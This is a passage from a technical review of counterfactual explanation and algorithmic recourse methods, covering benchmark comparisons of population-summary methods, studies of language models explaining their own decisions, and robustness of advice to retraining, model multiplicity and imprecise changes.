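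*DISCOVER* (Gu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) solves the same problem without the model's gradients. The total distance is a sum of contributions from the records, so the method can rank records by contribution and edit only the top few in each round. It proposes several edited versions of the dataset by random or genetic search, queries the model and keeps the version with the lowest total. The current dataset is always among the options, so a round cannot increase the total if η stays fixed. After the last round, the method applies the same statistical check and returns nothing if the dataset fails.

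Gu and colleagues say the limit on edits makes the changes easier to interpret because it identifies the most influential records. However, the method ranks records afresh in every round, so the final dataset can contain many more edited records than the limit for a single round. It returns these records without rules or shared actions, so a lender that wanted a readable summary would still have to look for patterns in the edits.

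## What benchmark comparisons show

Researchers usually compare counterfactual methods by running them on public datasets and scoring the suggested changes with a program. Most tests of population summaries draw on the same five datasets:

| Dataset | Records | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 32,561 people from United States census data | Whether income is above $50,000 (24% are) |
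| COMPAS | 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida | High or low risk of reoffending |
| German Credit | 1,000 loan applicants | Good or bad customer (30% are bad) |
| Default Credit | 30,000 credit card holders | Whether the person will default (22% do) |
| HELOC | 10,459 records on home equity credit | High or low credit risk (about half each) |

In a typical run, researchers train a classifier on part of a dataset and select the people in the rest who receive unfavorable decisions. They run the method on these people, edit each record according to its output, and run the classifier again. Many repeat this with five or ten different splits of the data and report the average. Nobody acts on the advice, so 100% coverage means only that every edited record received a favorable decision.

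Small datasets make the scores coarse. Ley and colleagues point out that half of German Credit would contain only about 150 people whom a model rejects. Each person would therefore account for about 0.7 percentage points of coverage.

### Methods for one person

For years, papers used different data splits, models and definitions, so their scores were hard to compare. CARLA, a software library that Pawelczyk and colleagues released in 2021, put many methods and measures in one place but did not standardize the models, the data preparation or the limits on changes to inputs. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) standardized all three and tested 14 methods on 18 datasets.

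No method in the benchmark was best on every measure. The main comparison covers seven methods for explaining individual decisions, tested on seven classification datasets, with results averaged over a logistic regression and a small neural network. Most of these methods flipped every decision, so they differ little in validity.

The methods differed in the changes they proposed. CADEX, which adapts techniques for making adversarial examples, proposed the smallest changes, and DiCE changed the fewest features, but both tended to produce profiles in regions with few real records. SACE, which builds its answers from real cases, stayed close to the data but proposed much larger changes. This trade-off is unsurprising, because the nearest point across the approval line often lies in a gap between typical refused people and typical approved ones. Reaching a profile that resembles many real people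 therefore takes a larger change.

One method, PPCEF, seems to avoid the trade-off, since it made the second-smallest changes and scored near the top for plausibility. However, PPCEF looks for profiles that are common according to a normalizing flow, a neural network that estimates how dense the data are in each region, and CEL measures plausibility with the same kind of network. Furman also helped to design PPCEF. The result would be more convincing with a plausibility measure that PPCEF does not optimise.

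Speed varied more than anything else. C-CHVAE was the fastest of the seven methods, at 12 seconds on average, and CEGP, which steers its search towards typical examples, was the slowest, at 474 seconds. The original gradient method of Wachter and colleagues, which is not among the seven, took less than a second.

### AReS in four tests

The scores of AReS, the rule-based method for populations, depend heavily on who ran the test:

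| Test | Version and limits | Datasets | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawal and Lakkaraju | AReS, up to 20 rules | COMPAS, German Credit, bail decisions | 40% to 100% |
| Ley and colleagues | AReS, about 10,000 seconds | COMPAS, German Credit, Default Credit, HELOC | 1.7% to 85% |
| Kavouras and colleagues | Fast AReS, four actions | All five in the first table | 6% to 75% |
| Furman and colleagues | AReS | Adult | 17% |

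In their own test, Rawal and Lakkaraju reported that AReS had the highest coverage in five of nine combinations of dataset and classifier and tied for the highest in a sixth, but the methods they compared it with were weak. No other method for summaries existed, so they used methods for individuals. One was the exact method of Ustun and colleagues, which handles only linear models. For other classifiers they ran it on linear approximations, and in one case it got only 10% of the refused borrowers in German Credit approved. A search that found a counterfactual for everyone who had one would have covered at least as many people as any summary.

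Ley and colleagues added two datasets with many more numerical features. AReS covered 45% to 85% of people on COMPAS and German Credit, 7% to 31% on Default Credit, and 2% to 5% on HELOC. HELOC has 23 features, all numerical. When each is split into ten bins, few people share the combinations of values that AReS needs for its rules.

AReS also reached the time limit in five of the twelve cases, including all three on HELOC, and Ley and colleagues acknowledge that several more hours can raise its coverage. Their faster version, Fast AReS, covered 93% to almost 100% of people on Default Credit in less than 40 seconds. Rules of this form can therefore cover that population, but the original search was too slow to find them.

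Fast AReS achieved only 11% to 32% coverage on Default Credit when limited to four actions. The models differed too, but the limit probably explains much of the drop. Rawal and Lakkaraju found that coverage levelled off only when a summary had about 10 to 15 rules, so four is a severe restriction for this method.

Some of the gaps are harder to explain. On COMPAS with a neural network, AReS covered 99% of people in the paper that introduced it but 51% in Ley and colleagues' test. The networks may account for some of this difference, since each group trained its own and some networks leave people much further from a favorable decision than others. GLOBE-CE covered at most 70% on Ley and colleagues' network, which they attribute to some people having no recourse within the cost limit.

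The 17% in CEL is close to the 6% to 12% that Kavouras and colleagues found for Fast AReS on the same dataset. GLOBE-CE varies the size of the change, while GLANCE's actions have fixed sizes and AReS can return many rules. Furman and colleagues' explanation is therefore right about GLOBE-CE, but wrong that GLANCE also varies the size and that AReS seeks one fixed change for everyone. In this test, they set GLANCE to treat everyone as a single group, and it still got nearly everyone approved, but with larger changes.

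### GLOBE-CE and GLANCE with four actions

GLOBE-CE did well in a test by its developers, Ley and colleagues, who allowed changes with a cost of up to 10. With one direction, it covered between 58% and 100% of people, and its average cost was lower than Fast AReS's in ten of twelve cases. With three directions, it covered between 70% and 100%.

Kavouras and colleagues used the same cost scale but limited every method to four fixed actions. The table gives coverage and average cost for XGBoost, a classifier that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The GLOBE-CE figures are for a single direction.

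| Dataset | GLOBE-CE, own test | GLOBE-CE, four actions | GLANCE, four actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 78%, cost 1.8 | 87%, cost 4.7 | 99.5%, cost 3.0 |
| German Credit | 95%, cost 1.0 | 77%, cost 2.5 | 100%, cost 1.1 |
| Default Credit | 96%, cost 1.1 | 84%, cost 17.2 | 98%, cost 3.7 |
| HELOC | 58%, cost 2.4 | 28%, cost 32.7 | 99%, cost 20.0 |

Allowing only four sizes of change is expected to raise the cost. But several of these averages also exceed Ley and colleagues' limit of 10. GLANCE's cost of 20 on HELOC is equivalent to moving two features across their entire range. Much of its 99% coverage there would not have counted in the earlier test.

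GLOBE-CE kept its advantage in some cases. On HELOC with logistic regression, it covered 99.9% of people at an average cost of 0.66, compared with 1.55 for GLANCE. A single direction suits this kind of model best.

The averages can also hide large differences between splits of the data. For a neural network on HELOC, GLOBE-CE's coverage averaged 47% with a standard deviation of 45 points. Coverage is always between 0% and 100%, so it must have been close to 0% in some splits and close to 100% in others. A paper that reported only one split could have greatly overstated or understated the method's coverage.

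### Why average cost favours low coverage

Kavouras and colleagues count one method as better than another if it dominates on coverage and average cost. They compared GLANCE with five competitors on five datasets and three classifiers. Counterfactual explanation trees failed to finish on Adult, which left 72 comparisons. GLANCE was better in 41 and worse in one. It lost that one narrowly to GLOBE-CE with three directions, which covered 99.96% of people at a cost of 11.07, while GLANCE covered 99.94% at 11.24.

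GLANCE had a lower average cost than the single-direction version of GLOBE-CE in 13 of 15 comparisons, but it beat Fast AReS on this measure in only one of 15. Fast AReS never covered much more than 75% of people and often covered less than 20%, which explains its low averages. Average cost excludes everyone a method fails to help, so a method that helps only the people nearest to approval gets a low average.

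On Default Credit with a neural network, for example, Fast AReS covered 19% of people at an average cost of 1.0, and GLANCE covered everyone at an average cost of 1.2. Suppose 1,000 people were refused, and GLANCE's actions had a cost of 1 for 800 of them and 2 for the other 200, which averages 1.2. GLANCE would have helped about four times as many people as Fast AReS at a cost of 1, plus 200 others, but the comparison would still have no winner because Fast AReS had the lower average cost.

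Comparing costs at equal coverage is fairer. When Kavouras and colleagues capped GLANCE's coverage, its costs fell and it beat all the competing methods. Rawal and Lakkaraju also averaged cost over successful recourses only, so unequal coverage makes their cost comparisons less fair too.

Even at equal coverage, these costs don't measure effort. The unit, often called a decile, is a tenth of the feature's range rather than a tenth of the people. If incomes in a dataset run from zero to $1 million, a rise from $30,000 to $130,000 has a cost of 1, and so does changing whether the person has a telephone. Ley and colleagues concede that real costs depend on the person, the time and the other changes being made, and that modeling someone's true difficulties might require improperly breaching their privacy. They therefore left better cost estimates to later work.

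### The optimal trees

Chatzis and colleagues use a different measure to evaluate SOGAR, the method that finds optimal trees. They add the share of people who are still refused to the average size of the changes, measured in percentile shifts, so failures raise the score instead of being left out. They call this total "invalidity". They tested six methods with three classifiers on Adult, German Credit, a bank marketing dataset and the records of employees at risk of leaving. SOGAR had the lowest total in all twelve combinations of dataset and classifier.

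The total conceals different kinds of result. Here are four of them, with GLANCE for comparison:

| Dataset and classifier | GLANCE: cost | GLANCE: still refused | SOGAR: cost | SOGAR: still refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, neural network | 0.47 | under 1% | 0.02 | 0% |
| Adult, neural network | 0.96 | 0% | 0.03 | 3% |
| Bank marketing, XGBoost | 0.69 | 3% | 0.21 | 26% |
| Adult, XGBoost | 0.96 | under 1% | 0.30 | 34% |

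SOGAR clearly did better than GLANCE on German Credit, where it got everyone approved at a small fraction of GLANCE's recourse cost. On Adult with XGBoost, it left a third of people refused, so whether it did better there depends on how many refusals the lender will accept to save the others effort. In the total, one more refusal per 100 people counts the same as one more percentile of cost for all 100. GLANCE or GLOBE-CE got more people approved than SOGAR did in ten of the twelve combinations.

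The comparison also favours SOGAR by design, because SOGAR minimises this measure of cost and GLANCE and GLOBE-CE do not. Chatzis and colleagues reported only the SOGAR tree with the lowest total. A lender who wanted nearly full coverage would choose another tree from the front, but the comparison doesn't include that tree's cost.

Each method did best in its own authors' experiments: AReS in Rawal and Lakkaraju's, GLOBE-CE in Ley and colleagues', GLANCE in Kavouras and colleagues' and SOGAR in Chatzis and colleagues'. The authors had similar advantages in all of these tests, since they chose the datasets, the cost measure and the limit on length, and knew best how to tune their own method. Even if they acted in good faith, these results are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

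Results that recur in other groups' tests deserve more trust. Furman and colleagues, who entered no summary method of their own in CEL, found near-perfect coverage for both GLOBE-CE and GLANCE. Chatzis and colleagues found the same in most cases, although both methods competed with theirs. Both groups got poor results from T-CREx, which gives people regions to aim for. Furman and colleagues report very low success rates, and in Chatzis and colleagues' results it left more than half of the people refused.

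### Running times

Running times in seconds varied widely between methods and between tests of the same method:

| Method | Ley and colleagues | Kavouras and colleagues | Chatzis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AReS | 101 to about 10,000 (limit) | not tested | 12 to 2,363; over an hour on Adult |
| Fast AReS | 9 to 127 | usually 150 to 400 | not tested |
| GLOBE-CE | 2 to 12 | up to 30 | 6 to 205 |
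| GLANCE | not tested | usually under 300 | 8 to 47 |
| Counterfactual explanation trees | not tested | up to 17,000; unfinished after 20 hours on Adult | 151 to 439; over an hour on Adult |
| SOGAR | not tested | not tested | 26 to 1,248 |

The runtimes come from different machines and settings, so only large differences mean much. GLOBE-CE and GLANCE are fast enough to rerun whenever a developer changes a model. SOGAR is slower, but its runtime covers the whole front of trees, while the other runtimes are for a single summary.

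### Language models on their own decisions

A large language model can also act as the classifier. A user describes an applicant in words, asks for a decision, and then asks what would have changed it. This needs no search program, but the model has to predict its own behaviour and may get it wrong. Researchers check the answer by giving the altered description to the same model in a new conversation, without its earlier answers.

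*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested whether seven open models could produce counterfactuals for their own decisions on six datasets. Success depended heavily on the task. On film reviews, 42% to 99% of the altered texts got the requested label. On descriptions of people from census data, one small model hardly ever produced a counterfactual, and the other six succeeded 6% to 100% of the time.

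School maths problems were the hardest. The task was to rewrite a problem so that its answer became a given number, and six of the seven models succeeded at most 6% of the time. In one case, the requested answer was 25, but the model wrote a problem whose correct answer was 22 and then solved it as 26. Keeping the earlier conversation in context raised one model's success rate on these problems from 0% to 86%, probably because the context included the requested number. A test that doesn't start a new conversation can therefore be badly misleading.

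A counterfactual can flip a model's decision without being a small change. To measure how small the changes were, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, used datasets with only two to four features. One contained every combination of 80 ages and 24 levels of education, or 1,920 people. The researchers asked each of seven models for a decision on every person, so they knew exactly where each model's decisions changed and which counterfactual was nearest.

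When asked for a counterfactual without further conditions, OpenAI's o3 always gave one that changed its decision. But its answers overshot the nearest counterfactual by 16% of the data's range on the income dataset, 42% on the house price dataset and 50% on the heart disease dataset. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the dataset in 46% of cases. Across all models and datasets, only 3% of answers were the nearest possible counterfactual.

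When the models were then told to make the smallest change that would work, they changed too little. On the income data, the average share of valid answers fell from 97% to 36%. The valid answers were much closer to the minimum, but only 15% of all answers matched it exactly. For a refused applicant, changing too little is worse than changing too much, because following the advice would lead to another refusal.

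Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of the failed counterfactuals. The models' decisions were stable, since 91% of one model's failed counterfactuals still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Arithmetic was not the whole problem either. In a separate test, o3 always picked the closest of four candidates. In 30 written reasoning traces from another model, they found no attempt to predict its own decisions, and it reasoned as if the classifier were some other system. Explicit instructions to predict its own decisions raised the validity of its counterfactuals only from 21% to 23%.

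A program could make better use of the first kind of answer by taking a change that flips the decision and shrinking it step by step, querying the model each time. This is similar to how the growing spheres method restores features to their original values. The program's result would then be based on the model's actual decisions, but it would need more queries.

Larger models are better at editing a text to flip their own decision about it. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on film reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another. With a plain request, success ranged from 3% for a model with one billion parameters to 95% for one with 32 billion. Each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points. The edited texts mostly stayed similar to the originals, but the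 study can't show how close the edits were to the smallest that would have worked, because nobody can list every possible edit to free text.

Kalyvas and colleagues also asked models to name the decisive words first and then change only those. For the largest Qwen model on film reviews, this made the edits smaller and moved them closer to the words people had marked as important, but it also reduced the share of flipped decisions from 94% to 83%. An explanation can therefore look more sensible while describing the model less accurately.

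All three studies used models from mid-2025 or earlier, so stronger current models may do better. Training can also help. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change their behaviour, using the results of running the edited prompts. Both models improved substantially on new cases and came close to Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that was given the same conversations. Two smaller models also learned to predict each other's behaviour as well as their own. The skill therefore seems to come from examples of how a model behaves, and there was no sign that a model has special access to its own workings.

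Explanations in ordinary prose may be more useful than exact counterfactuals. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's explanation of one answer helps predict its answer to an altered case. The model's own explanations helped more than explanations from other models. In one example, about whether an employee would soon leave, all five predictor models were right when given the model's own explanation and wrong when given another model's. Predicting a yes-or-no answer takes less precision than finding the smallest change that would reverse it.

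## What happens when the model or the input changes

Suppose applicant A follows the lender's advice and earns $10,000 more, which brings their score to exactly 10. In the meantime the lender has raised its threshold from 10 to 10.5, so it refuses A again. Advice with a margin of another $2,500 would have protected A, but it would have been harder to follow, and the extra income would have been unnecessary if the threshold had stayed at 10.

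The smallest change is the most fragile because it puts a person right on the approval line. Benchmarks that test the exact change on the original model can't detect this. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, list 35 methods that try to make advice robust, and sort them by what changes:

| What changes | Example | Methods |
|---|---|---|
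| The model, through retraining | The lender raises its threshold to 10.5 | 18 |
| The choice among equally accurate models | Another model gives savings more weight | 3 |
| The change that the person makes | A's raise turns out to be $9,900 | 9 |
| The input that the method explains | Someone almost identical to A gets unrelated advice | 5 |

### Retraining

A lender may retrain its model to include new data, correct errors or delete a customer's records. Applicants who follow the lender's advice can also change the data. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) found that shifts in the data can invalidate a significant share of recommendations, including those from methods that stay close to real records.

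Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, measured this with pairs of datasets. They trained one model on each, generated advice from the first model and checked it on the second. One pair consisted of the original German Credit data and a version with its coding errors corrected. Another came from small-business loans in California at different times, and the third from students at two Portuguese schools. The table shows how much of the advice still worked on the second model, and its average cost, for logistic regression:

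| Method | Corrected credit data | Business loans over time | Students at another school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search (Wachter and colleagues) | 54%, cost 1.0 | 31%, cost 3.6 | 29%, cost 8.4 |
| Integer programming (Ustun and colleagues) | 53%, cost 0.9 | 16%, cost 1.5 | 43%, cost 5.3 |
| ROAR (Upadhyay and colleagues) | 94%, cost 3.1 | 98%, cost 3.1 | 67%, cost 10.9 |

Almost all of this advice had worked on the first model. Correcting the coding errors invalidated nearly half of the ordinary advice about credit, although the figures varied a lot between splits of the data. About half of the advice would be expected to still work if it put people exactly on the approval line and the line was equally likely to move either way. The lower rates suggest that the other models mostly became stricter for these people.

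ROAR, the robust method, prepares for the worst model within a permitted range. It looks for the x′ that minimises

max over δ of [loss of the model with weights w + δ at x′] + λ × cost(x, x′)

Here w is the list of the model's current weights and δ is a small change to them. ROAR finds the δ that does most damage to its current suggestion, adjusts the suggestion to cope with it, and repeats. For the lender, suppose that each of the two weights could move by up to 0.1. The worst case for applicant A is

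1.9 × income + 0.9 × savings ≥ 10

With savings of 2, A now needs an income of 4.32, so the safe advice is to earn about $13,200 more. A has to earn the extra $3,200 to be protected against every model in the range, including many the lender will never use.

ROAR did much worse in a later test, reported in *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango, 2024). On diabetes data, only about 41% of its suggestions still worked after the researchers retrained a neural network, compared with 85% to 94% for the growing spheres method, which isn't designed to be robust. ROAR's changes were also more than ten times as large, even though the researchers had searched for good settings. One likely reason is that ROAR replaces a neural network with a linear approximation around each person, which can get the direction of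 the approval line wrong. Upadhyay and colleagues had already seen a milder form of this problem with a neural network on the credit data, where 22% of ROAR's suggestions failed even before retraining.

Kayastha, Gkatzelis and Jabbari (2024), in *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, show that gradient descent may also stop at a poor solution because the worst model depends on whether each feature is positive or negative, and so can change abruptly during the search. Their algorithm changes one feature at a time and recalculates the worst model whenever a feature reaches zero. They prove that it finds the best worst-case solution for linear scores and for models such as logistic regression that convert a linear score into a probability. It ran 10 to 100 times faster than ROAR. For neural networks, it still relies on a linear approximation.

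They also let the lender use a forecast of its next model. Suppose the lender expects to lower the weight on income to 1.9 and leave savings alone:

| Assumption about the next model | Extra income for applicant A |
|---|---|
| No change | $10,000 |
| The forecast is right | $12,100 |
| Both weights fall by 0.1 | $13,200 |

A setting β determines how far the method relies on the forecast. With β = 1 it ignores the forecast and prepares for the worst, and with β = 0 it trusts the forecast completely. For values in between, the method minimises

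β × (extra loss in the worst case) + (1 − β) × (extra loss if the forecast is right)

Each extra loss is measured against the best solution for that case, and includes the effort the change takes as well as the risk of refusal. In the experiments, giving up a little worst-case protection often made the advice much better when the forecast was right. With full trust in the forecast, the results got sharply worse as it became less accurate. The proof of optimality covers only the two extremes of β. The researchers also used artificial forecasts, which they made by adding fixed amounts to a model's weights. A real lender may know that it plans to tighten its policy, but it would have to express that plan in numbers.

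Stępka and colleagues replace the worst case with a probability. Their method, BetaRCE, has four steps:

1. Retrain the model many times with the kinds of change the lender expects. The main experiments used 32 retrained models.
2. Take a counterfactual from any ordinary method and count how many of the retrained models approve it.
3. Use the count to calculate a cautious estimate of the share of all such models that would approve it.
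4. If the estimate is too low, search outwards from the counterfactual for the nearest point that passes.

The estimate comes from a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion. If all 32 models approve, one can be 95% confident that at least 94% of such models would. If one refuses, the figure falls to about 88%, so a lender that wants at least 90% needs all 32 to agree. The lender can reuse the same models for every applicant. An outside auditor who can only query the lender's model cannot use this method.

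Stępka and colleagues tested three kinds of retraining on six datasets. The results here are for neural networks on the HELOC credit data, with a target of 90% for BetaRCE. A new seed starts training from different random numbers, and resampling draws a new training set from the same records.

| Method | Still valid, new seed | Size of change | Still valid, resampled data | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
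| Growing spheres | 75% | 2.8 | 79% | 2.8 |
| FACE | 72% | 2.3 | 72% | 2.3 |
| BetaRCE | 90% | 2.9 | 88% | 4.5 |
| RobX | 96% | 3.9 | 96% | 3.9 |

With new seeds, BetaRCE greatly increased reliability while adding almost no distance. With resampled data, it missed its target slightly, which Stępka and colleagues attribute to the 5% uncertainty the method allows. Some points may also pass by luck, because the search tests many points against the same 32 models and keeps one that passes. RobX, an older method that looks for points whose whole neighbourhood scores well, did better with resampled data and needed a smaller change. However, users must tune RobX for each dataset, and its settings don't directly correspond to a probability.

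The guarantee covers only the kinds of retraining in step 1. It would not protect applicant A if a recession led the lender to raise its threshold, because none of the 32 models reflects that change. The lender could protect A against that too by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period. The lender would then bear the risk, which it may be reluctant to do if it changed the model because the old one approved too many bad loans.

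### Equally accurate models

Even without new data, a lender can often choose among several models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Researchers call this *predictive multiplicity*. Suppose the lender is considering a second model that approves an application if

income + 2 × savings ≥ 10

Applicant A scores 7 on it. The smallest change that satisfies the first model is $10,000 more income, and the smallest that satisfies the second is $15,000 more savings. Neither change satisfies both models. The smallest change that does is about $3,300 more income and $13,300 more savings, a total of about $16,700. If A can add at most $15,000 in total, A can satisfy either model, but no single change will satisfy both.

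For this reason, Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, questioned giving people the smallest change. They found that advice leading to profiles typical of real data required larger changes but carried over better from one model to another. The results of Stępka and colleagues do not support this as a general rule. FACE always ends at a real record in a well-populated region, yet on both datasets in their main comparison, its advice still worked after retraining with a new seed less often than advice from growing spheres did. A new seed is a simple case of multiplicity, since the data and model design stay the same.

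Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, measures how much harder it is to satisfy several models at once. The experiments use groups of models that passed a test of accuracy and people whom at least half of the group refused. Each person has a budget, which limits the straight-line size of the change after every feature has been put on a common scale. These are the success rates on German Credit with a budget of 2:

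| Requirement | 24 linear models | 12 decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Some change works for one model, on average | 92.5% | 99.5% |
| Every model has a change that works for it | 64.4% | 94.5% |
| One change works for all the models | 57.2% | 53.4% |
| Jabbari's method finds such a change | 57.1% | 53.4% |

With decision trees, nearly everyone could satisfy each model separately, but only about half could satisfy all twelve with one change. The method found almost every shared change that existed, so a better search would hardly have helped. Raising the budget to 3 made a shared change possible for 90.9% of people, and raising it to 5 made one possible for everyone.

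The method, ORPM, works like a repeated game. It first gives every model the same weight and finds the change within the budget that does best on the weighted average. It then raises the weights of the models on which this change does worst, and searches again. Over many rounds, the search concentrates on the models for which a good change is hardest to find. The models can be of different types, which ROAR's range of model parameters does not allow.

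Jabbari proves that the result approaches the best possible one if each search is nearly exact. With 24 models and the 200 rounds used in most of the experiments, the proof guarantees only that the loss is within about 0.25 of the best, on a scale from 0 to 1. In practice, the share of working suggestions had usually stopped rising by round 200. For neural networks, the individual searches are not guaranteed to be nearly exact.

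A suggestion that works for every model in a known group may fail for other models. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, every ORPM suggestion worked for all 24 linear models. When Jabbari drew 50 more models of similar accuracy, none of the suggestions worked for all 50. ElliCE, a competing method that accounts for a continuous range of models, succeeded in 99% of cases. On four of the other five datasets, ORPM did at least as well as ElliCE on unseen models.

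Requiring a change to satisfy every model can also widen gaps between groups. On the same credit data with 12 decision trees, people under 40 were on average 6.7 percentage points less likely than older people to have a change that satisfied a single model. The gap was 29.5 points for a change that satisfied all 12. A lender can avoid this burden by committing to one model, but an applicant who plans to approach several lenders would still face it.

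### Imprecise changes

People rarely make exactly the change that a method recommends. Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Recourse*, give the example of someone who needs a raise of $500 and gets $499.95. They define the *invalidation rate* as the probability that a recommendation fails when small random errors affect the result. If the errors follow a bell curve and are equally large for every feature, the rate is approximately

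1 − Φ(margin / (σ × slope))

The margin is how far the score lies above the threshold, σ is the typical size of an error, and the slope is the score's steepest rate of increase. Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The smallest change that reaches the threshold has a margin of zero, where Φ is one half, so it fails half the time, however small the errors are.

Suppose that applicant A's final income and savings each typically differ from the plan by $1,000. The lender's slope is √5, or about 2.24, and the formula gives:

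| Acceptable risk of failure | Score to aim for | Extra income |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | $10,000 |
| 25% | 10.15 | $10,750 |
| 5% | 10.37 | $11,800 |
| 1% | 10.52 | $12,600 |

The method, PROBE, lets the person choose an acceptable invalidation rate. It adds a penalty to the usual loss whenever the rate is above that level, then follows the gradient until the rate is low enough. In experiments on several real datasets with simulated errors, PROBE's suggestions required about a third as much change as those of two worst-case methods and were also more robust. One was ROAR, which is designed for changes to the model. The other, by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, protects against every error up to a given size, including very unlikely ones.

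These results depend on a guess about how people behave, since the researchers drew the errors at random and did not observe anyone following advice. An applicant who can see their own payslip might wait until their income is high enough. With the lender's formula, earning more than the target never counts against the applicant. With some other models it can, and Jiang and colleagues describe a fictional applicant whom a model would approve at £55,000 but refuse at £55,100. A margin in one direction would not help this person, who needs a target with approved profiles on every side.

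### Different advice for similar people

Suppose a third lender approves anyone with an income or savings of at least 5. Applicant E has an income of 3.1 and savings of 3, and applicant F has an income of 3 and savings of 3.1. The smallest change that would get E approved is $19,000 more income, and for F it is $19,000 more savings, so two almost identical applicants get unrelated advice.

An exact method at least prevents the cost from jumping in this way. E could copy F's data and then follow F's advice, so their costs differ by no more than the distance between them. Still, the distance may greatly understate how hard it is for F to save $19,000, and F could fairly ask why E got different advice.

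Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that some models make such jumps unavoidable. Their theorem covers any explanation that gives one number per feature. SHAP and LIME produce such numbers, and so does a counterfactual explanation, if one takes the difference between x′ and x. The theorem concerns two properties:

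- The explanation *provides recourse* if it points towards a change that would satisfy the person, whenever one lies within their reach. Only the direction matters.
- The explanation is *robust* if it varies continuously, so that a tiny difference between two people never causes a jump.

The theorem assumes that people can move at most some distance δ, and that the possible profiles include a straight line longer than δ along which they are free to move. It also assumes that whether a change satisfies a person depends only on the model's output before and after the change, and that some change in output would satisfy a person who is not already satisfied. Under these assumptions, there is a continuous model for which no explanation method has both properties.

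One feature is enough to show the idea of the proof. Let the model's output be x², and suppose that people can move by up to 2 and want to raise the output by at least 1. Anyone below −0.75 has to move left, anyone above 0.75 has to move right, and those in between can do either. The explanation must therefore be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75. If it is continuous, it must equal zero somewhere in between, where it gives no direction to a person who could succeed by moving either way.

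Fokkema and colleagues found the same failure in an experiment with profile photos. Their model accepted a photo if the person and the background differed enough in brightness. For one rejected photo, SHAP, LIME and two gradient-based methods all produced flat maps that gave no useful direction, although darkening the background would have been enough to get it accepted. The idea for the experiment came from van Erven's failed attempts to submit a photo for a Dutch railway card.

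The paper's title is broader than its theorem, which shows only that problematic models exist. If the approved profiles form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of them never leaves it, the nearest counterfactual in straight-line distance is unique and varies continuously with the applicant's profile. In the earlier examples, this is true of the first lender and of the second, which requires both income and savings to be at least 4. It is not true of the third, which accepts either one, because its approved region has a corner cut out of it. Many neural networks and decision trees also have approved regions that are not convex. The theorem does not cover retraining, since it compares different people under one fixed model.

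One remedy is to return several options. E could learn that $19,000 more income or $20,000 more savings would be enough, and F could learn that $20,000 more income or $19,000 more savings would be. The lists are nearly identical, and each applicant can choose. Fokkema and colleagues suggest explanations of this form because a set of directions can change gradually, while a single direction has to jump. Their idea is preliminary, and they did not test it on people or real lending data. DiCE already returns several counterfactuals, but because it starts from random points, E and F might still get different lists.

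Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) showed in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* that a developer can also deliberately build a model whose explanations mislead an auditor.

### Population summaries

Whether a summary is steadier than individual advice depends partly on its form. Applicants A and B have the same savings and incomes of 3 and 2. If the lender raises its threshold to 10.5, three summaries that all had full coverage at 10 give different results:

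| Summary | Coverage at 10.5 |
|---|---|
| Income +1 for A, income +2 for B | 0% |
| Income +2 for both | 50% |
| "Raise income", with the amounts recalculated | 100% |

When a whole group is given the same action, some people do more than they need to, which happens to give them a margin against later changes. The people who needed the full action have no margin. The direction of an action can remain correct after every amount attached to it is out of date, so it may be a more durable description of the model, but this doesn't help an applicant who has already acted on the old amount.

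The most relevant measurements come from Kavouras and colleagues, who ran GLANCE on five splits of each dataset. They called a method unstable if the standard deviation was above 5 percentage points for coverage or above half the average for cost. GLANCE's coverage was stable in all 15 combinations of dataset and classifier, with a standard deviation of at most 3.2 points. Its cost was stable in all but one, Adult with XGBoost, where the average cost was 4.9 and the standard deviation 3.4.

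These figures show that GLANCE performs about equally well on different samples, but not that it recommends the same actions. "Raise income" on one split and "raise savings" on another could have identical coverage and cost, yet a lender would draw different conclusions about its model from each. There is little other evidence, because the experiments on retraining and multiplicity described above tested only individual advice. A direct test would build a summary for one model, retrain the model, and measure the old summary's coverage and how many of its actions reappear in a new summary.

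## What follows when people act on the advice

The tests in the previous sections edit a record and query a model again. An applicant who wants a different decision has to change their circumstances, for example by finding a better-paid job or repaying a debt. Such a step can affect other facts that the model uses, so the recommended change may be larger or smaller than the applicant needs. If many applicants follow the advice, they also change the population that the lender's model scores.

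### Changes that cause other changes

Suppose applicant A saves half of any raise, so each extra unit of income also raises A's savings by 0.5. A unit of income then adds 2.5 points to the score instead of 2. A is 2 points short, so an income rise of 0.8 units is enough. The plain counterfactual explanation gave the required rise as a full unit, which is $2,000 too much.

A ends up with an income of 3.8 and savings of 2.4, which is the mixed change from the first section. Its changes add up to 1.2, compared with 1 for raising income alone, but it now takes less effort because A only has to act on income and savings change as a result.

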